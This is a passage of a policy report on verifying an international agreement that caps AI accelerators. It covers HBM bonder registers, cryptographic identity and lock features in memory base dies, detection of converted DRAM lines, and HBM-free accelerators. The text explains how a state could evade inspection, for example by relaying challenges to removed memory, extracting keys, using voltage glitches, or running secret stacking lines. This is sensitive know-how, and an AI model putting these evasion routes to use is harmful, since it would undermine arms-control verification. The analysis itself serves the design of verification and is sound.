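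The original bill named certain lithography machines and low-temperature etchers, and an amendment later removed the blanket ban on the etchers, as Tom's Hardware reported. Neither type of machine is a bonder, but a committee text from the US House of Representatives (2026) would have federal agencies list key chokepoint equipment, which could include hybrid bonders.

The bill has also angered governments whose help a register would need. Germany and four other EU countries backed Dutch opposition to it at a meeting on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). A register might be easier for them to accept than a ban, because their companies could keep selling machines if they reported the sales.

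### Machines that would be missing

Many of the relevant machines are already in China. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. In April 2025 TrendForce relayed a Korean report that Chinese memory makers were ordering more thermocompression bonders. At a Shanghai trade fair in March 2026, Hanmi showed two new bonders for joining processors and HBM, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026).

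An agreement would have to cover the makers' past sales as well as new orders. Inspectors could ask each maker for a list of every bonder it had ever sold that can stack HBM, then try to find each machine. With sales of around 280 in nine months, the total is probably no more than a few thousand, so the job would be large but feasible. If an owner couldn't produce a machine or proof that it was scrapped, inspectors should assume that it still works.

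Public records can't replace the makers' own lists. Hanmi announced an order of 44.2 billion won (about $30 million) from SK Hynix in June 2026 (김, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 한미반도체에 TC본더 442억원 발주…HBM4 생산 확대 신호탄*). Three months later, Hanmi supplied packaging bonders to a Taiwanese foundry but did not name the buyer or the amount. The order was thought to be just below the size at which companies must disclose orders (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급*).

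Using customs data, Rhodium Group found that the average price of lithography machines imported into China more than tripled between early 2022 and early 2024, while prices for comparable ASML machines rose about 20 percent worldwide. Chinese companies were evidently buying more advanced models, but the averages couldn't show which ones or where they went.

Second-hand machines are harder to track because they can pass through several dealers. A memory maker that moves to HBM4 may sell bonders that still work for HBM2E, and a government that needs accelerators would want them. Dealers should have to report sales as makers do, and owners should remain responsible for a bonder until the next owner registers it. Older bonders may lack secure logs, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras and seals.

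General-purpose machines are a bigger gap. Ordinary flip-chip machines, which place dies without thermocompression, cost about $450,000 and place 3,000 to 10,000 dies an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. They are less suitable for thin, closely spaced HBM dies, but a government might use them anyway by tolerating low yields or designing a coarser stack. Registering every flip-chip machine, wafer grinder and tester would cover much of the ordinary chip industry. It would be more practical to register all the bonders and TSV etchers, and the other machines only at plants that handle HBM or DRAM wafers with TSVs.

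The register would be weakest for machines that China makes itself. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026) reports that three Chinese companies are developing equipment for HBM:

| Company | Reported equipment | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Naura | TSV etching, film deposition, cleaning | Whether memory makers use it in mass production |
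| Maxwell | Hybrid bonding | Whether it is ready for mass production |
| U-Precision | HBM packaging | What it makes and whether it sells it for HBM |

Naura is the most established of these Chinese toolmakers, with about 30 percent of China's market for etching machines. Maxwell may matter more to inspectors, because a Chinese hybrid bonder would let a plant stack memory without any of the foreign bonders on the register. Tom's Hardware expects yields to improve more slowly with new Chinese machines, especially if the plants lack good inspection and testing equipment. That would waste memory dies, but a government could still make enough stacks for a small cluster.

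The US government has tried to slow these companies by restricting their supplies. Naura is on the US Entity List, so American companies need a license to sell to it. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added a control on items that would go into Chinese chipmaking machines. Rhodium Group doubted that losing American suppliers would hold these companies back much, because they had spent years stockpiling parts and finding other sources.

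If China joined the agreement, Naura, Maxwell and U-Precision would have to report their sales like any other maker, and inspectors could check those figures against the parts the companies bought and the machines in their customers' plants. If China stayed out, its foreign suppliers could still report the bonders they had sold it, but the total would only be a minimum, so inspectors could not use it in the formula to calculate an upper limit on China's output.

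## Putting identity features in the memory's base die

Memory makers' records can identify the first buyer of a stack of high-bandwidth memory only if the stack still carries its identifying number. The best place for an electronic number is the base die at the bottom of the stack, because all data entering or leaving the memory passes through it.

Until recently, base dies had little room for complex circuitry. SK Hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). 권's *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…‘맞춤형 HBM’이 허문 반도체 경계* (2026) explains that with HBM4, the base die took on more functions and makers began to switch from DRAM processes to the logic processes used for processors. Logic processes fit far more circuitry into the same area, which leaves space for security features.

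### Who makes the base dies

HBM4E, the next version of HBM4, is due in 2027. Several entries in the HBM4E column come from Korean press reports, and SK Hynix has said that some of the reports about its plans are untrue.

| Memory maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | TSMC, 12nm-class logic process | TSMC's 3nm process under consideration, with Intel as a possible second supplier |
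| Samsung | Its own foundry, 4nm logic process | Its own 4nm process, and reportedly TSMC's 3nm for Nvidia |
| Micron | Made in-house | TSMC, for standard and custom versions |

Samsung (2026) confirmed its 4nm process when it announced mass production of HBM4 in February. Micron has not followed the move to logic processes, at least for HBM4. The Korea Herald's *Nvidia-qualified chip marks pivotal step in Samsung’s push* describes Micron's base die as DRAM-based. In Wccftech's *Micron Ships Industry’s Fastest 11 Gbps HBM4 Modules*, Micron's chief executive calls it an "advanced CMOS base die", which could describe either a DRAM or a logic process.

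Some customers now want base dies designed for their own accelerators. In August 2026 Nvidia announced NVHBM, a custom stack whose base die contains the memory controller, the circuit that manages reads and writes. Until now the controller has been in the GPU. Nvidia reportedly asked all three memory makers to use TSMC's 3nm process for this die (박, 2026, *미증유의 길 들어선 메모리…HBM도 '고객과 설계하는 시대'*). Samsung had no confirmed contract with TSMC in mid-September, but a month later it had reportedly agreed (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*).

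AMD and Broadcom may also ask for base dies made on TSMC's process. TSMC would then make the base dies for most leading accelerators, and an agreement could introduce a new identity feature largely through one foundry. Inspectors would also get a count of Samsung's custom stacks from TSMC instead of relying on Samsung. But the trend toward TSMC could change direction, since memory makers are looking for more suppliers, according to *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026).

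### A readable serial number

HBM already has an electronic serial number. JEDEC's standard for the HBM2 generation requires an 82-bit identification register with these fields, among others:

| Field | Size | Use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 4 bits | Identifies Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron, the only makers with codes |
| Manufacturing site | 4 bits | Points to a plant, once the maker explains its codes |
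| Year and week | 16 bits | Separates new memory from old stock |
| Serial number | 34 bits | Identifies the individual stack |

A 34-bit number has about 17 billion possible values, enough for more than 250 years of production at the 2025 rate. The register is readable through a test port that follows the IEEE 1500 standard. At the port's top speed of 50 megahertz, reading 82 bits takes less than two microseconds and doesn't disturb the data in the memory. According to Vatsal Patel's *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500* (2024), every generation through HBM3 has included the port, which can be used to read a unique device ID.

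An agreement should still require the register explicitly in HBM4 and later generations, because custom stacks may depart from the standard. A manager at the test-equipment maker Advantest said in an article published by Design & Reuse that customers increasingly ask for functions suited to their own chips.

The memory maker would program the number at the factory and include it in the shipping record. The packaging plant would then record which eight stacks went into each accelerator. Enrollment would require only these two steps, and makers could start almost immediately.

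The number is harder to check once the memory is in a finished package, because the test port connects to the processor and inspectors normally have to read the number through the processor's circuits and software. A dishonest owner could change that software to report the expected numbers even if the package contained different memory. For a sample of packages, inspectors would therefore need to use trusted test equipment or remove a stack and read it directly.

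A serial number, like a lot number, is most useful after a seizure, because it doesn't reveal that anything is wrong until someone finds the accelerator. If the stacks in a seized accelerator had been removed from other packages, their serial numbers would lead back to the first buyer. The manufacturing date would also show whether the memory could have come from a stockpile made before the agreement.

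### A cryptographic identity

Anyone who can read a serial number can copy it. With a cryptographic identity, the stack instead proves that it holds a secret without revealing it. Published work on such features mostly covers accelerators, so the memory versions described here, including the lock in the next part, are adaptations rather than existing designs.

The base die would generate a secret key during its first test and keep it permanently. It would also produce a matching public key, which anyone may know. The memory maker would send the public key and serial number to the inspectorate, which would add them to its register and sign a certificate for the stack. To check the stack later, an inspector sends it a random number *r*, called a challenge. The base die returns a signature:

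*s* = Sign(secret key, *r*)

The inspector then uses the public key from the register to confirm that *s* is a valid signature of *r*. Each check uses a new random number, so a cheat can't reuse an old answer. The processor passes the messages along but can't forge an answer, so inspectors need to trust it much less than when they read a serial number.

This makes it possible to detect missing memory without finding where it went. If someone strips the stacks from a declared accelerator, it can no longer respond to identity checks. Repeated checks are essential because hardware can be removed after it passes the first one. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

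A cheat could also have the declared accelerator forward the challenge over a network to its old memory in a secret data center, and the memory would send back a genuine signature. CNAS describes using response times to estimate how far a chip is from a trusted server, and the same method could expose memory on another continent. It would be much less useful over short distances, because a signal can travel 100 kilometers through optical fiber and back in a millisecond. The simplest defense is for inspectors to disconnect the accelerator's server from every network before sending the challenge.

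The identity also makes fake scrap harder to pass off. If the stacks in a failed package still respond, inspectors can confirm that they match the shipping record before shredding them. A completely dead stack can't respond, so a plant with an unusual number of dead stacks would need closer inspection.

A cryptographic identity doesn't stop a memory maker from leaving stacks out of the register. If inspectors found an unregistered stack, its lack of a certificate would be strong evidence of a violation, but the stack would work normally in a secret accelerator.

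### A lock between the memory and the processor

A lock would make memory useless outside the accelerator the inspectorate had approved. The memory factory would ship its stacks locked. After attaching eight stacks to a processor, the packaging plant would send the inspectorate the identities of the processor and the stacks. If they matched a declared order, the inspectorate would return a signed authorization, and each stack would permanently record the identity of its processor. Every time the accelerator started, each stack would send the processor a challenge and transfer data only if the response was correct.

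A lock could permanently record the processor's identity in fuses like those JEDEC's HBM2-generation standard already requires, which a customer can blow after packaging to repair faulty memory cells. The lock would also need the cryptographic circuits and a way to block the data.

A lock that permanently ties memory to one processor suits HBM better than ordinary memory. Computer owners often replace ordinary memory modules, so the lock would annoy many of them. Nobody normally replaces HBM, because a fault in one stack makes the whole package useless, as Vatsal Patel points out. Legitimate owners of HBM would therefore lose little from the lock.

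This feature would address the removal of memory from weak processors. Patel and colleagues think the packages in the early 2025 scheme used weak, low-temperature solder to make the memory easy to remove. With a lock, the buyers could still have removed the stacks, but they would not have worked with Huawei's processor. Stacks stolen on the way to the packaging plant would be useless too. One broker quoted a price of $4,000 for a smuggled stack, so making stolen memory worthless would remove a strong incentive to steal it.

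In the field, the lock would need little routine checking. Inspectors would occasionally move a stack from a sample package to another processor and confirm that the stack didn't work there. They would also compare authorizations with declared production. A plant that obtained authorizations for 80,000 stacks but declared only 9,000 eight-stack accelerators would have to account for the remaining 8,000.

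Cheats could try leaving the original processor connected to the memory's control lines to answer the challenge, while routing the data to a more powerful processor. Encrypting all the data between the memory and its approved processor would prevent this. A circuit that encrypts 16 bytes per cycle at 1 gigahertz handles 16 gigabytes per second, so a Rubin stack, which transfers 2.4 terabytes per second, would need 150 of them. They might fit on a modern base die, but they would add heat and delay, and the processor would need matching circuits.

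Custom stacks may give some of the same protection by accident. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* reports that custom base dies can have their own interfaces. If a stack taken from an Nvidia accelerator had such an interface, a processor designed for standard HBM probably couldn't use it. A state with good chip designers would only be inconvenienced, because they could copy the interface once and use it for every stolen stack.

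### How secure the keys would be

Identity features in the base die would have to resist a government that has the memory in hand and wants to reuse it. CNAS notes that designers don't usually build commercial hardware security features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. For accelerators that report their location, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the chip's private key as the main security problem, because a thief could use the key to fake the location. Someone who stole a memory stack's key could similarly imitate the stack after it had been removed.

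Giving every stack its own key limits the damage from a single extracted key. A hidden cluster of 4,000 Blackwells needs 32,000 stacks, so a cheat who took them from declared accelerators and wanted to hide the removal would have to extract 32,000 keys. This would be slow if the cheat had to take each chip apart under a microscope, but a design flaw that exposed keys through the test port could make it quick. A cheat might also be able to break the lock without any keys. If a brief change in voltage made the base die skip its check, the same trick might work on every stack of that design.

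*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses a stronger defense, an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. A crowded package has no obvious room for an enclosure around a single memory stack. An enclosure around the whole accelerator would be easier to build and would also protect the processor.

The inspectorate's signing key needs even more protection, because whoever stole it could certify as many stacks as they liked. The parties could divide the key so that signing required cooperation from, for example, the United States, China and South Korea. This would also prevent any one government from secretly issuing certificates, but any of the three could delay production by refusing to sign.

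### Who would trust the designer

Putting the feature in the base die means trusting whoever designs the die. 박 quotes a researcher at the South Korean university KAIST who says memory makers still control most of the design while customers make requests, but who thinks customers could eventually design most of the die's functions. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix has a base-die design team in California that works directly with American customers.

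China would have good reason to worry about this arrangement. A designer could add a hidden command that disabled the memory or revealed its contents, which include the parameters of whatever AI model is running. The concern is stronger for designs like NVHBM, where the base die manages the data as well as relaying it. CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency promoted it as a security device, but it contained a back door that let government officials read private data.

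A small, separate identity circuit with a published design would be easier to trust. Each party could test the design and then compare it with base dies chosen at random from production. But it would be very difficult to confirm that every transistor on a 3nm die matches the published design, and each custom version would need its own review. A cryptographic identity can produce a false alarm but can't turn anything off. Governments would worry most about the lock, since a flaw or a political dispute could stop a country's accelerators from starting.

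### Cost, delay and older stacks

The identity circuit would probably be cheap compared with the rest of the base die. The Korean newspaper Herald Business, cited by TrendForce, estimates that SK Hynix's HBM4 base die already costs three to four times as much as one of the DRAM dies above it. Redesigning and retesting would add a more noticeable cost, because customers would have to requalify the changed stack. Long-term contracts also make it hard for memory makers to pass on new costs.

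Samsung plans to send out custom HBM samples in 2027, when TrendForce expects Micron's standard HBM4E to enter larger-scale production. Much of the design work on those products must already be under way, so a cryptographic identity would be more realistic in a later revision or in HBM5, for which Samsung plans a 2nm base die, according to TrendForce. The lock would take longer because memory and processor designers would have to agree on how it works. By comparison, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor for existing accelerators in less than two years, whereas nobody can add a new base die to an existing stack.

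Memory makers produced roughly 65 million stacks in 2025, all of which will lack the new features. Inspectors could read the serial numbers of stacks still in storage and seal the trays. For stacks in declared accelerators, they could collect the numbers through the processor and check a sample more carefully. Neither method would work on a hidden stockpile, and introducing locks would make unlocked memory more valuable to anyone planning to cheat.

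### States that make their own base dies

A government with its own foundry and memory maker could leave the feature out. China is the obvious example, and Huawei already has its own custom stack. If China joined the agreement, its makers could include the identity circuit in declared stacks and use a plain base die in secret ones. Both versions would work, and inspectors would see the difference only if they found the secret stacks.

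Inspectors would therefore have to account for base dies as well as stacks. The number of base dies used should match the number of new registrations, after allowing for scrap and for stacks still being assembled or tested. If one government controls both the foundry and the memory maker, inspectors would have to count the base-die wafers themselves at the foundry.

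## Detecting the conversion of ordinary DRAM lines

The DRAM dies above the base die in an HBM stack come from factories that mostly make ordinary memory for phones, PCs and servers. A memory maker could switch some of those production lines to HBM without declaring it, and the resulting stacks would not appear in its HBM records.

### What an ordinary line lacks

Wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary DRAM are alike through most of production, so a converted line differs only in its die design and a few added steps.

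| | Ordinary DRAM | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Die design | 32 memory banks on a DDR5 die | 256 banks on an HBM4 die, plus space for TSVs |
| TSVs | None in most products | In every DRAM die except the top one |
| Solder bumps | One side, if any | Both sides, except on the top die |
| Thinning | Moderate | Down to 20 to 25 micrometers in the tallest stacks |
| Stacking | Rare | Usually 8 or 12 DRAM dies on a base die |
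| Testing | Wafers and single chips | Wafers, then complete stacks |

A bank is a block of memory cells that can work independently of the others. HBM gets its bandwidth by running many banks at once, so data paths and power wiring take up more of the die, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*.

According to *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), conversion mostly means adding machines that form the TSVs and more capacity for making bumps. The TSV machines are the main bottleneck, so the industry now measures HBM capacity by how many wafers they can process a month. This measure leaves out the top die of each stack, which has no TSVs. Inspectors who counted only dies with TSVs would therefore miss one of the DRAM dies in a stack of twelve.

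Lower density and yield explain most of why HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit. Patel and colleagues give 0.296 gigabits per square millimeter for one of SK Hynix's DDR4 dies and 0.16 for its HBM3. For yield, 85 to 90 percent is normal for mature DRAM of that generation, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. HBM yields were around 50 to 60 percent in 2024, according to TrendForce's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer* (2024). Using the middle of each range:

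wafers per bit, compared with ordinary DRAM = (0.296 ÷ 0.16) × (87.5% ÷ 55%) ≈ 2.9

Better yields would reduce this ratio, but newer generations need larger dies for the same capacity. Micron says the ratio is still rising.

### How long conversion takes

TrendForce estimated in 2023 that new TSV equipment would take 9 to 12 months to deliver and test (*Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%*). A year later, it reported that makers had needed at least two quarters of practice to reach stable yields on HBM3 and eight-die HBM3E. If the second stage starts only after the first ends, steady production begins at least 15 to 18 months after the equipment is ordered.

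A company's HBM output depends heavily on its experience. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* reports that forecasts for Micron's HBM output in 2024 fell by half, to about 20,000 wafers a month, mainly because the company lacked experience with TSVs. Two years later Micron was expanding much faster. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly to Add 60K HBM Wafers/M, Reaching 100K by Year-End* (2026) cites estimates of 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and about 100,000 by the end of 2026. It also cites a report that Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from around 60 percent to nearly 80 percent in six months.

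The stacking stage is easier to convert. SK Hynix turned an ordinary DRAM packaging line at its M10F plant into an HBM line by replacing some of the equipment and changing the materials, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM expansion*. This raised the company's capacity from 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix had to get permits from the local fire department before starting, and inspectors could ask to see such permits.

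A plant that has made HBM before could convert fastest, because it already has the machines. *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits* (Han and Kuo) reports that Samsung moved capacity from HBM to ordinary memory, freeing about 80,000 wafers a month. A cap on accelerators would push every HBM maker to do the same. Unless someone removed or sealed the TSV machines, the maker could switch back without ordering anything, delayed only by the two quarters or more that HBM takes to produce.

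### From wafers to accelerators

Inspectors can estimate how many accelerators a converted line could supply:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × overall yield ÷ (dies per stack × stacks per accelerator)

Overall yield here means the share of DRAM dies that end up in a working stack. For example, 10,000 wafers a month, with 500 dies per wafer and a 50 percent overall yield, would supply about 39,000 accelerators a month if each accelerator used eight stacks of eight dies.

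The figure of 500 dies is realistic. Epoch AI assumes that a stack measures 11 by 11 millimeters and that the outer 3 millimeters of a wafer are unusable. A standard approximation, which allows for the incomplete dies around the edge, gives:

dies per wafer ≈ π*r*² ÷ *A* − 2π*r* ÷ √(2*A*)

With a usable radius *r* of 147 millimeters and a die area *A* of 121 square millimeters, the formula gives 502 dies per wafer. An older 16-gigabit HBM3 die would be about 100 square millimeters at the density above, so around 610 would fit.

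Assuming eight dies per stack is reasonable for older memory, but TechInsights found twelve in each stack of an Nvidia B300. The table covers both stack heights at 10,000 wafers a month. The last column is for a hidden cluster of 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, which needs about 34,000 twelve-die stacks.

| Overall yield | Where the figure comes from | Accelerators a month, 8 dies per stack | Accelerators a month, 12 dies per stack | Wafers for 4,000 Blackwells |
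|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wang and colleagues' estimate for CXMT's HBM3 | 19,500 | 13,000 | 3,300 |
| 50% | Low end of TrendForce's range for 2024 | 39,100 | 26,000 | 1,600 |
| 60% | Samsung's HBM4 in early 2026 | 46,900 | 31,300 | 1,400 |
| 80% | Samsung's HBM4 in September 2026 | 62,500 | 41,700 | 1,000 |

Packaging failures would reduce the monthly figures by another few percent. The reported yields may also cover different steps, since only the CXMT estimate separates die yield (35 percent) from stacking yield (70 percent).

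Stack height matters almost as much as yield. Going from twelve dies to eight gives 50 percent more accelerators from the same wafers, each with a third less memory. Shorter stacks are also easier to make. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-die stacks survive bonding, compared with 89 percent of twelve-die stacks. In practice the difference is larger, because taller stacks accumulate more small misalignments and need thinner dies. SK Hynix made its dies 40 percent thinner to fit twelve into the height of eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix preps for Nvidia Blackwell Ultra and AMD Instinct MI325X*. A party that wanted as many accelerators as possible from a secret line would probably choose eight-die stacks.

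The formula gives too high a figure if inspectors use a plant's capacity instead of the number of wafers it processed. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025) cites press estimates that put HBM capacity at the end of 2025 at 170,000 wafers a month for Samsung and 160,000 to 170,000 for SK Hynix. With Micron, the total was about 380,000 a month, or 4.6 million over a full year. The 2025 market was roughly 65 million stacks. If each stack had twelve DRAM dies, the makers sold only about 170 dies per wafer of capacity, or 34 percent of 500. Part of the gap arises because this calculation applies year-end capacity to the whole year, though capacity was lower in earlier months. Samsung's output also lagged behind its capacity.

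### A small share of a very large output

Ordinary DRAM production is so large that a tiny part of it could supply a hidden cluster. The table combines Wang and colleagues' forecasts of total DRAM capacity at the end of 2026 with TrendForce's figures for HBM. The last column assumes a 50 percent yield and twelve dies per stack.

| Maker | All DRAM, wafers a month | HBM | Ordinary DRAM | Accelerators a month from 1% of ordinary DRAM |
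|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | 150,000 | 570,000 | 14,800 |
| SK Hynix | 595,000 | 150,000–200,000 | 395,000–445,000 | 10,300–11,600 |
| Micron | 385,000 | 100,000 | 285,000 | 7,400 |

Together the three companies would process nearly 1.3 million wafers of ordinary DRAM a month. The 1,600 wafers needed for 4,000 Blackwells are less than an hour of that output, and a cluster ten times larger would take about nine hours. Inspectors who watched only the declared HBM lines would not see any of this production.

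Outside estimates of DRAM capacity aren't nearly accurate enough to reveal the conversion of ordinary lines. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025) relays a projection that Samsung's total capacity will be in the mid-600,000s of wafers a month in late 2026, about 70,000 below Wang and colleagues' figure. That difference could supply memory for 180,000 accelerators a month.

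Estimates of Samsung's HBM capacity are similarly unreliable. In December 2025, the Korean press reported that Samsung would go from 170,000 to 250,000 wafers a month during 2026, partly by converting existing lines. In September 2026, another report said Samsung was processing about 150,000. Samsung may have converted much less than planned, or one figure may have measured capacity and the other production. Either way, outsiders could not tell how much Samsung had converted, even though it had little reason to hide it.

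### Signs of conversion, from most to least reliable

| Rank | Sign | Why it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New TSV and bonding machines | Most ordinary DRAM lines need neither | Misses machines already on site |
| 2 | Larger dies with a different layout | Ordinary dies have no room for TSVs | Inspectors have to see the wafers |
| 3 | Unstacked wafers going to another site | A secret stacking plant needs a supply of them | Memory makers move wafers between buildings all the time |
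| 4 | Purchases of stacking materials | Some have few suppliers | A small line needs very little |
| 5 | Falling sales of ordinary memory | Each converted wafer reduces ordinary output | The change is tiny, and prices can hide it |

New machines rank first among the signs of conversion because a plant has to order them months before it can use them, and a register of machines would record the delivery. Other buyers may also notice the orders if machines are scarce. *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Hanmi, the leading maker of bonders for HBM, warned in July 2026 that demand could exceed supply from 2027. But that shortage might disappear under a cap on accelerators, and neither delivery records nor other buyers' reports would help detect conversion at a plant that had made HBM before.

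A plant that converts to HBM can less easily avoid changing the die, since even with old machines it has to print the HBM design on its wafers. At the densities Patel and colleagues give, a 16-gigabit DDR4 die is about 54 square millimeters and an HBM3 die of the same capacity is about 100. Nearly 1,200 of the DDR4 dies would fit on a wafer, about twice as many as the HBM dies. Size alone isn't proof, because a 32-gigabit ordinary die at the DDR4 density would be larger than the HBM die. Inspectors should therefore compare the layout, including the number of banks and the areas set aside for TSVs, with the product the plant declared.

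Wafer shipments are a weaker sign because so many are legitimate. Finished wafers go to back-end plants such as P&T6 in Cheongju, where SK Hynix is adding HBM4 packaging equipment, according to *SK Hynix readies HBM4 packaging push as Nvidia demand grows* (Wang, 2026). Unfinished wafers travel too. Samsung reportedly planned to turn a line that made flash memory into an "end fab", which would do the late steps of DRAM production, including the wiring, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Ends Last 2D NAND Line as Early as March* (2026). Inspectors would have to match every shipment with a receipt at a declared site, because the 1,600 wafers for a small cluster would fill only 64 carriers, too few to noticeably change the volume of traffic.

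Stacking materials include temporary adhesives, bonding films and the liquid that SK Hynix injects between dies. SK Hynix developed this liquid with one supplier, Namics, so a new customer for a similar product might be noticeable. But a party could easily store enough before an agreement began, because the quantities are tiny. If the gaps between dies are 10 micrometers high, filling them in 34,000 twelve-die stacks takes about half a liter. The process would use somewhat more, since some liquid is wasted and some covers the outside of the stack.

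Revenue from ordinary memory is a poor sign of whether a company has converted its lines. World DRAM revenue rose 59.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 58 to 63 percent in the same quarter, so makers could have earned the extra revenue without selling any more memory. A company could have converted a tenth of its ordinary lines that quarter and still reported record revenue. Sales volumes would be more useful, but 1,600 wafers over a year are only 0.05 percent of Micron's ordinary output.

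### Which plants inspectors would have to cover

A party could move stacking to a secret site more easily than any other step, since a single bonder could supply a small cluster. Every stack has to pass through this step and finished stacks are easy to count, but inspectors who covered only the declared stacking plants would have no wafer count from which to detect dies going to an undeclared plant.

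Full accountancy at every DRAM fab would solve that problem, but it would require tracking well over a million wafers a month that have nothing to do with AI accelerators. A much lighter check would catch most conversions. A fab that declares no HBM should make no wafers with TSVs, apart from any declared for stacked server memory. Inspectors could confirm that the fab has no TSV machines, or that the seals on them are intact. At a fab that makes both HBM and ordinary DRAM, cameras could count the wafers entering the TSV machines, and the maker would have to account for the dies from each wafer. The top dies in HBM stacks need a separate count because their wafers don't go through these machines.

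Inspections are practical because few companies make DRAM. According to Evertiq, seven companies earned more than 99 percent of the industry's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The inspectors' list should also include end fabs and any flash-memory plants that switch to DRAM. Quarterly visits would probably be enough for fabs without HBM, since new TSV equipment takes much longer than three months to arrive and pass its tests. Fabs with sealed TSV machines would also need cameras, because their owners could restart production much sooner.

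A party could in principle etch the vias after the wafer leaves the fab to avoid the check, but the die would still need room for them. Inspectors should therefore photograph a random sample of wafers at every fab to look for that space. If 1,600 of the 3.4 million ordinary wafers that Micron processes in a year carried an HBM design, a sample of about 6,400, or 18 a day, would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

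## Dealing with accelerators that do without high-bandwidth memory

Checks on DRAM plants, stacks and packages would miss an accelerator that uses no high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A state could probably train a fairly capable model on such hardware today. It would need more electricity and roughly two to six times as many processors, but slow memory accounts for surprisingly little of that increase.

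### Four substitutes for HBM

Graphics cards use GDDR, a type of DRAM that sits in separate chips around the processor. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on up to 96 RTX 5090s, Nvidia's top gaming card. The model did about as well as small models that Alibaba released in 2024.

Cerebras, an American company, makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. The processor keeps its working data on the wafer itself, so it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging. The company's CS-2 system has only 40 gigabytes of on-chip memory, while a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes Cerebras's solution, a separate memory service that stores the whole model and sends it to the processors one layer at a time. Each processor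 works on different data, and the service combines the results. Speed rises in proportion to the number of systems, up to 64.

*Jais 2* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centered models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The developers did nearly all of the training, everything but a form of reinforcement learning, on up to 64 Cerebras CS-2s. This is the best evidence that a large model doesn't need HBM. It also took few wafers, at most 64, because each CS-2 has a single wafer-sized processor.

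Less evidence is available on the other two substitutes, LPDDR and DRAM bonded directly to the logic die. LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones and laptops, holds a lot of data but moves it slowly. The startup d-Matrix had test chips with DRAM stacked on logic in 2025, but it designs its chips for running models, not training them. No large training run on either type of hardware seems to be public.

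| Memory | Example | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Capacity | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Packaging | Large model trained on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR | Nvidia RTX 5090 | 210 (16-bit) | 32 GB | 1.8 | Conventional | Only a small one, with 2 billion parameters |
| LPDDR | Nvidia DGX Spark, a desktop computer | Up to 1,000 (4-bit) | 128 GB | 0.27 | Memory in separate chips | None public |
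| On-chip | Cerebras CS-2 | 62,500 (headline figure) | 40 GB | About 20,000 | One uncut wafer | Yes, with 70 billion parameters |
| DRAM bonded to logic | d-Matrix test chips | Not public | Not public | Not public | Dies stacked directly | None public |

The speeds in different rows aren't comparable, because they use different number formats and Cerebras's figure probably counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The CS-2 is also an older product, and its successor has twice the advertised speed.

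Nvidia also designed a data-center chip with GDDR, the Rubin CPX, which it announced in 2025 with 128 gigabytes of memory and up to 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. SemiAnalysis estimated its bandwidth at 2 terabytes per second, a tenth of the HBM version's, and its memory cost per gigabyte at less than half. It would have used conventional packaging, so inspectors at CoWoS plants would never have seen it. The chip was for reading users' prompts, which needs a lot of computing power but little bandwidth. It had disappeared from Nvidia's plans by 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*. Nvidia turned instead to a chip from Groq, whose processors rely on on-chip memory rather than HBM. Huawei's 950PR also does without HBM.

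### The roofline calculation

Whether slow memory matters depends on how much work a chip does with each byte it fetches. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, explains the standard way to calculate this. A chip's speed can't exceed the smaller of two figures:

peak speed, or bandwidth × operations per byte

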